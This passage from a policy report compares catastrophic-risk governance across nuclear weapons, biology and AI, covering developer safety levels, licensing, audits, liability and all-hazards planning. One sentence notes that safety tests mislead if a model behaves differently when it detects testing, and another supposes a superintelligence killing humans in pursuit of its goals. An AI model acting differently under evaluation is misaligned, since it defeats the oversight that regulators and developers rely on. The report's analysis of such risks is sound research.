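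In 2023 the AI company Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on this system. They require stricter security and stricter limits on use for models with more dangerous abilities. Mengesha notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds under other names.

Setting stricter precautions for greater dangers transfers well as a category, since it makes sense in almost any domain. As a measure, it lacks some of the foundations it has in biology. Doctors know what Ebola does from past outbreaks, and engineers can test whether a filter stops a virus. An AI developer learns what a model can do only by testing it, and may miss an ability that users later discover. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule it out. That was sensible, but it shows how uncertain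 the classification is. The mousepox experiment is a closer parallel than Ebola, since those researchers also learned what they had made only after making it.

The greater difference is that an AI developer writes its own levels, does much of the testing and chooses when to move up. It can also rewrite the policy. Anthropic, for example, had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But the revision also introduced "Risk Reports" and "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", so outsiders may learn more about the risks.

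One argument for the change is that if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a pause by one company may prevent little harm and leave the market to someone less careful. But every company can make this argument about its rivals. A related provision lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. Mengesha describes this provision as a relaxation of Anthropic's commitments.

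A laboratory's precautions reduce the risk of an accident even if laboratories in other countries don't take them. Suppose two laboratories each have a 1% chance of a leak. If one cuts its chance to 0.1% and the other changes nothing, the total falls from about 2% to 1.1%. The same reasoning applies to accidents with a company's own AI model, so competitors' lack of safeguards is a weak reason for the company to drop its own. It is a stronger reason when the risk is misuse, because a criminal can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, just as a terrorist can look for a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders.

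Mengesha mainly objects that developers' policies concentrate on prevention and include little on how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would act together if prevention failed. He proposes a public register where each of them would file plans for particular scenarios, so that officials could find gaps and contradictions before a crisis. He cites experiments in which people stopped contributing to a common defence when they didn't know where the threshold for disaster lay, partly because they couldn't count on others to act. A register would reduce uncertainty about what others would do. Companies may resist it because a published plan limits their freedom to change course, so he suggests rewarding those with good plans, for example with access to public computing.

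### Why national regulation transfers better

Hatz describes the literature on domestic safety rules as quite optimistic, with good reason. Reactor regulation relies mainly on a government's authority over an identifiable operator. Most leading AI developers are also companies with offices, data centres and customers that a government can reach, so a regulator can act without first winning the trust of a rival state.

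**Licensing.** In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that developers prove to a regulator that their activities keep specified risks below a set limit. This burden of proof comes partly from nuclear safety. Designers of American reactors must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years per reactor, so a country with 100 reactors at that limit would expect one such accident a century. For AI-enabled biological weapons, the paper's illustrative limit is one in 100,000.

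Regulators can easily place the burden of proving safety on AI developers, as they do on nuclear operators, but the developers can't calculate risk in the same way. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of core damage by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, many of which have long records. An AI model has no comparable parts. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 tests without a failure, and the results would still be misleading if the model behaved differently when it detected that it was being tested.

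Wasil and colleagues would therefore also look at evidence from inside the model and from its training. In 2024 they knew of no case where research on the inner workings of models had meaningfully strengthened an argument that a model was safe. Until such methods improve, a regulator could still license developers on conditions that inspectors can check, such as strong security and a tested emergency plan. That would be a weaker guarantee than the nuclear one, but stronger than a company's own assurance.

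Incident reporting needs the least prediction, because developers only have to recognise that something has gone wrong. Hatz cites a proposal that developers should decide beforehand which events count. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. Regulators in nuclear power and aviation have learned a lot from small failures. Reporting works less well for a catastrophe that arrives without earlier warnings, and a company may be slow to report an event that could lead to a lawsuit.

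**Audits.** Some of the researchers in Hatz's review suggest dividing the work, with private auditors checking a company's management and security while a public body tests the most dangerous abilities. The value of an audit depends heavily on whether the company can refuse it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Six American technology companies agreed to outside auditors in a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). A good auditor could still find problems, but a company would face no legal penalty for ignoring them.

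**Liability.** Hatz also reports interest in nuclear liability law as a model. The insurance it requires is workable because reactors rarely fail together, whereas a flaw in a popular AI model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a claim in a year. It expects an average of one claim a year whether or not the risks are independent. If they are independent, it will receive more than five claims in fewer than one year in 1,000. If every customer depends on the same model and its failures harm them all, the insurer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of receiving 1,000 claims at once. Governments might have to cover such losses, as they may after a very large reactor accident.

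Nuclear law can hold the operator responsible because each reactor has only one. An open-weight model may have thousands of operators, and its developer can't supervise them. Making the developer pay for any harm they cause might stop companies from publishing powerful models, while making each operator pay for its own harm would leave most victims of a large disaster without compensation.

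## Can one classification serve every catastrophic risk?

Measures transfer unevenly between nuclear weapons, biology and AI, but a single set of categories might still organise all of them. One way to test this is to sort the ten running examples under each of the four principles and count how often each principle yields a clear classification.

Each principle needs definite categories. The instruments are regulation, international agreements, research funding and institutional measures. The stages are the three defence layers, and a safeguard can be located in society, around the technology or inside it. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) divides risks into environmental change, technology disasters, large-scale violence and natural disasters. These four categories are easier to apply than Klinke and Renn's six classes because they separate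 accidents from attacks.

### Ten measures under four principles

The sorting below is original to this report, and another analyst could place some measures differently. It is based on what each measure is meant to do, not on its side benefits.

| Measure | Instrument | Stage | Kind of risk | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspection | Several: agreement, institution | Prevention | Violence | Several: society, around |
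| Treaty limiting warheads | Agreement | Several: prevention, response layer | Violence | Society |
| Crisis hotline | Agreement | Several: prevention, response layer | Violence | Society |
| Coded locks on weapons | None | Prevention | Violence | Inside |
| DNA order screening | Regulation | Prevention | Violence | Several: around, inside |
| Laboratory containment rules | Regulation | Prevention | Technology | Around |
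| Vaccine research funding | Research funding | Response layer | Several: technology, violence, natural | Society |
| Wastewater surveillance | Institution | Response layer | Several: technology, violence, natural | Society |
| Food reserves | None | Resilience | Several: violence, natural | Society |
| Compulsory reactor insurance | Regulation | Prevention | None | Society |

A ceiling on warheads acts at two stages because it may make war less likely and also limits how much damage a war could do. Governments agree to IAEA inspection by treaty, but the inspectors put physical seals and cameras around the nuclear material. Coded locks and food reserves still do not fit any of the four instruments.

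DNA screening counts as regulation only where a law requires it. It also falls under two locations, because suppliers check orders outside the buyer's laboratory, while the American policy of November 2026 also requires machines inside the laboratory to block unauthorised jobs. Reactor insurance fits none of the risk categories because reactor accidents are not global catastrophes, but it still belongs under prevention because it encourages operators to be careful.

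| Principle | One category | Several | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Location | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Instrument | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Kind of risk | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Small differences between these scores mean little. Vaccines could also count as resilience if they kept essential workers alive late in a pandemic, and containment rules help prevent theft as well as accidents. Accepting both points would lower the score for stage to seven and for kind of risk to five. A different set of ten measures would also change the scores.

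A high score can also come from a vague category. Six of the eight measures with a clear location fall under "society", which covers both a warhead treaty and a grain store. Two measures picked at random from those eight share a category 54% of the time, compared with 19% for instrument. Instrument therefore distinguishes the measures better, although two of them fit none of its categories.

Only the laboratory containment rules fall into a single category under all four principles. This suggests that no one principle can replace the others, and that an analyst should choose among them based on the question. For example, a legislator drafting a bill needs to know the instrument, and a planner looking for gaps in a pandemic plan needs to know the stage.

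Kind of risk has the lowest score, but its three "several" entries are useful because they identify measures that could reduce more than one kind of risk. These are also the only three measures that act solely after a catastrophe has begun, and none of the seven that help to prevent a catastrophe is marked "several".

### The case for all-hazards policy

Emergency managers often prepare for different disasters together, because a flood and an explosion both create a need for shelter, medical care and communications. *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sepasspour, 2023) extends this reasoning to global catastrophes. Rumtin Sepasspour, who wrote the report for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, also co-founded Global Shield, which promotes all-hazards policy.

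Sepasspour distinguishes two types of policy. Overarching policy manages catastrophic risks as a set, including efforts to govern, understand, prevent, prepare for, respond to, communicate about and collaborate on them. Examples are risk assessment, warning protocols and recovery plans. Cross-cutting policy concerns particular issues that could influence several catastrophic risks or be disrupted by them. It covers ten areas, including foreign policy, health, infrastructure, finance and culture.

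The ten areas cover most of what a government does, so the category excludes very little. A health minister could learn from it that catastrophic risk is relevant to her department, but would need much more detail to decide which programme to change.

A more limited argument is that governments have general weaknesses that make them bad at handling any extreme risk. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, begins its series of policy options for national governments with ways to understand the risks. It recommends that governments improve their risk management and foresight, take account of the future in their decisions, consider extreme risks together, and bring in more scientific expertise. It argues that politicians have strong incentives to focus on the short term, and that officials may lack technical knowledge or imagination. Correcting these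 faults could help a government whether the next threat was a virus or a war. But foresight reduces a risk only if someone acts on it, and CSER leaves mitigation, preparation and response to later parts of the series.

Baum and Barrett make a more concrete case, based on what people would need after a disaster. They describe two ways to make society more resilient. One is to keep civilisation working during the catastrophe, for example with spare capacity in supply chains, since many disasters would stop shipping, damage factories or keep workers at home. The other is to help survivors manage locally if global systems fail, through food stockpiles and alternative ways of growing food. Continuity of government belongs with these measures because somebody needs the authority to release stockpiled food or order a quarantine, even if the usual leaders are dead or out of contact.

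Some resilience measures help against only a few catastrophes. Baum and Barrett point out that stronger components in the electricity grid would help against a solar storm or the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, but not against other catastrophes. Resilience also achieves nothing if the initial disaster kills everyone, though they think only a small proportion of catastrophic risks are of this kind, such as a disastrous physics experiment or an artificial superintelligence that killed all humans in pursuit of its goals.

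Baum and Barrett find fewer general measures for prevention. Clean energy and farming reduce several environmental risks together, and better relations between states make all types of war less likely. Safe designs are specific to each technology, but rules for governing technology can be broader. They cite a proposal by Grant Wilson for one treaty on all catastrophic risks from emerging technologies, with common standards for precaution, laboratory safety and oversight of publications. Such a treaty would need general wording to cover both viruses and AI, and governments couldn't agree on inspection details even for biology alone.

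An all-hazards measure is also useful when nobody knows how large the risks are. A government can store food without deciding whether a volcanic winter is more likely than a nuclear one, though it still needs at least a rough estimate of both to decide whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

### Why prevention remains specialised

The case for domain-specific policy is that people who prevent different catastrophes need different knowledge, legal powers and information. For example, experience measuring plutonium does not prepare someone to judge an experiment on bird flu.

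A 2005 review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives some evidence for this view. The Department of Homeland Security had listed 36 capabilities the country needed for emergencies, from firefighting to intelligence analysis. GAO found that 30 of them applied to all hazards. All five prevention capabilities applied only to terrorism, because stopping an attack depends mainly on intelligence agencies and the police. One expert described the attack on the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 as a combination of five routine problems: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

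This matches the pattern among the ten measures, but the department's list covered national emergencies, not global ones. The list also had no capability for preventing accidents, such as better containment in laboratories, so it may make prevention look more closely tied to the police than it is. A general capability can also be too small. A hospital that can treat 50 extra patients has a capability for all hazards, but it would not cope with 5,000. Twelve of the fire, police and other emergency departments that GAO interviewed named biological and radiological attacks among the events they were least prepared for.

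Secrecy is another reason to keep some work separate. The people planning the department's national assessment expected classified information to limit what participants could share. The problem would be worse for nuclear weapons, since an official who coordinates food reserves does not need to know how launch codes work. A body that covered every catastrophic risk would have to either give many people access to secrets or leave its nuclear experts unable to explain their conclusions.

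However, separate agencies can miss problems that lie between them. Canada developed a common method of risk assessment partly because risks often cross departmental boundaries, as Public Safety Canada's *All Hazards Risk Assessment Methodology Guidelines 2011-2012* notes. A joint assessment doesn't have to treat all risks alike. According to RAND's summary of the assessment by Willis and colleagues, catastrophic risk has been increasing overall, but the outlook differs between hazards. People can therefore compare risks in one assessment and still leave most of the preventive work to specialists. The UK Government combines plans for individual risks with capabilities meant for many.

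### When a general measure is too weak

Critics of all-hazards policy can also argue that a measure designed for everything does too little about the risk that matters most. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, gives a formula that helps to test this. If catastrophes of different types occur independently, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one is

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

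Suppose, with invented figures, that over a century the chance of a global famine is 5% from nuclear war, 1% from a volcanic eruption and 0.1% from an asteroid. The total is about 6.0%. Food reserves that cut each of these chances by a fifth would lower the total by 1.20 percentage points. An arms-control agreement that cut the nuclear risk alone by 30% would lower it by 1.48 points. If the two cost the same, the arms-control agreement is better, even though it does nothing about volcanoes or asteroids.

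The result changes if the nuclear risk is also 1%. The reserves then lower the total by 0.42 points and the agreement lowers it by 0.30. General measures are therefore much more valuable when several risks are of similar size than when one dominates. People who think AI or engineered pandemics account for most of the danger have good reason to prefer specialised work, while those unsure which risk is largest have more reason to favour general measures.

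Cost matters as much as breadth. Baum and Barrett compare measures by how much each lowers the probability of a global catastrophe per unit of cost. They describe the choice of measures as a knapsack problem, in which someone with limited space picks the most valuable combination of items. The best combination could easily include both a food stockpile and a treaty on warheads.

The White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, an executive order from March 2025, told officials to recommend changes that would "move away from an all-hazards approach" to preparedness. For critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, it called for a "risk-informed approach" instead. But it also called for a national register that would quantify natural and malicious risks to infrastructure and help set budget priorities. Comparing hazards in this way is close to what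 supporters of all-hazards policy want from risk assessment, and it is compatible with spending most of the money on the largest hazards.

The "all-hazards" label also doesn't guarantee that a government will consider global catastrophes. Risk and Resilience Hub warns that the term does not mean a perfect plan for every conceivable disaster. Boyd and Wilson (2025) found that an official New Zealand draft briefing on resilience to hazards concentrated on familiar local ones and left out global catastrophic risk. They wanted it to include large-scale nuclear conflict, very large volcanic eruptions and bioengineered pandemics. New Zealand might escape the direct effects of a distant war but still suffer from a collapse in trade, so a list of local hazards could miss some of the country's worst problems.

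### When reducing one risk increases another

The table of ten measures lists the risks each measure is meant to reduce, but not those it might increase. For example, using nuclear explosives to deflect an asteroid would be listed under natural disasters, although its most worrying side effect would fall under large-scale violence.

*Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) examines how a nuclear deflection programme could affect the risks of both asteroid collisions and nuclear war. Other methods could deflect many asteroids, so nuclear explosives might be necessary only for the largest or those discovered very late. Collisions with these asteroids are extremely rare but could be devastating. However, a deflection programme might hinder nuclear disarmament or make the use of nuclear weapons in a conflict more likely. An article in Scientific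 American describes how asteroid deflection became an argument against abolishing nuclear weapons after NASA studied the options for Congress.

Baum's paper reaches no firm conclusion about the net effect. Asteroids follow known physical laws, but nobody can calculate how a deflection programme would affect how governments behave. The net effect also depends on how well nuclear deterrence works, which is unsettled. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary reports Baum's view, held with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would tend to increase risk overall.

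A calculation with invented figures shows why the answer is so uncertain. Suppose there is a one in ten million chance each year of an impact that only a nuclear explosive could prevent, and that it would kill four billion people. A programme that always worked would save an average of 400 lives a year. If a nuclear war would kill two billion, the programme would lose this entire benefit by raising the annual chance of war by

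400 ÷ 2,000,000,000 = 0.0000002

or one in five million. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, no historian or intelligence agency could detect a change that small. The same uncertainty works in the other direction, since a tiny improvement in deterrence would double the benefit. One sensible response is to improve non-nuclear methods of deflection first, because this would reduce the need for nuclear explosives without requiring anyone to settle the argument about deterrence.

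Several other measures involve similar trade-offs. Nuclear power could reduce climate change but make nuclear war more likely, for instance by spreading relevant technology. A world government might prevent wars but could become a permanent dictatorship. The same objection applies to Bostrom's proposals.

Baum and Barrett consider the decision whether to launch an artificial superintelligence another important case. A safe system might solve many other problems, so the decision depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without it. Suppose the other risks add up to a 10% chance of catastrophe this century and a safe superintelligence would halve it. The launch would then reduce the total risk only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe were less than about 5%. But this assumes the choice is between launching now and never. If developers could wait ten years and make the system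 safer, they should compare the danger of launching now with the danger from other sources during those ten years, which would probably be much less than 10%.

These trade-offs are a good argument for assessing risks together. An asteroid agency and a nuclear disarmament office have little reason to study each other's field, so each could do its own job well while their combined policies made the world less safe. A classification would be more useful if it recorded the risks a measure could increase as well as those it is meant to reduce.

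### Do governments choose better with a taxonomy?

To show that a taxonomy improves decisions, researchers would have to compare what officials choose with and without one. Baum and Barrett offer a framework for making choices but don't test whether officials who use it choose better. Barrett's paper comes somewhat closer, because it uses a model to estimate how much decision-makers would gain from better information. His example includes nuclear war, two types of object that could hit the Earth, and two measures. It suggests that research could be very valuable, especially when people consider several risks together. But Barrett calls the example highly idealised, and it assumes that officials will choose the most cost-effective option once they know what it is.

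GAO's review found that 30 of the 36 capabilities on the department's list served all hazards, but that it gave nearly three-quarters of its 2005 grant money for emergency services to programmes focused on terrorism. These received almost $2.4 billion, compared with about $960 million for all-hazards programmes. Of the 39 emergency departments that answered a question about the federal government's training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these focused on all hazards.

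Funding mostly followed the priorities set in law. After the attacks of 2001, Congress directed the largest grant programmes at terrorism, and one of them grew from about $109 million in 2001 to almost $1.1 billion in 2005. The department allowed more spending on equipment that could serve several purposes after state officials and emergency services complained.

This case doesn't prove that the taxonomy was useless. The list was new, and the department didn't expect to have its full system for directing investment until 2008. The number of capabilities also doesn't show how much each should cost, so spending three-quarters of the money on terrorism could have been right if those capabilities were the most expensive or the least developed. But the department had drawn up the list from 15 disaster scenarios chosen without regard to their likelihood, so it could use the list to identify what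 the country might need but not to decide what to buy first.

Governments can also end up with too many taxonomies. In its 2025 order, the White House criticized "overlapping and overbroad 'functions'" in federal planning and named six separate sets, including "National Essential Functions", "National Critical Functions" and "Emergency Support Functions". The administration wanted to shift responsibility to the states, so its complaint isn't neutral evidence. Still, adding a seventh set probably wouldn't help a local official who already has to work out which of the six applies to a broken water system.

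Research on a single hazard can influence a leader without any general classification. Baum and Barrett cite Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that studies of nuclear winter influenced his efforts to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. They also suggest that advocates link catastrophic risks to issues officials already care about, such as unemployment in the case of AI. Both examples suggest that a clear account of one danger may motivate a politician more than a complete classification of policy measures, although the classification could still help the officials who then draft the policy.

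An experiment could provide more direct evidence at little cost. Researchers could give groups of officials the same budget and the same list of 50 measures to choose from, arranged by stage for some groups, by hazard for others and in random order for the rest. If all the groups chose similar measures, the arrangement would have made little difference. If their choices differed, researchers would still need estimates of the risks to judge which group had chosen best.
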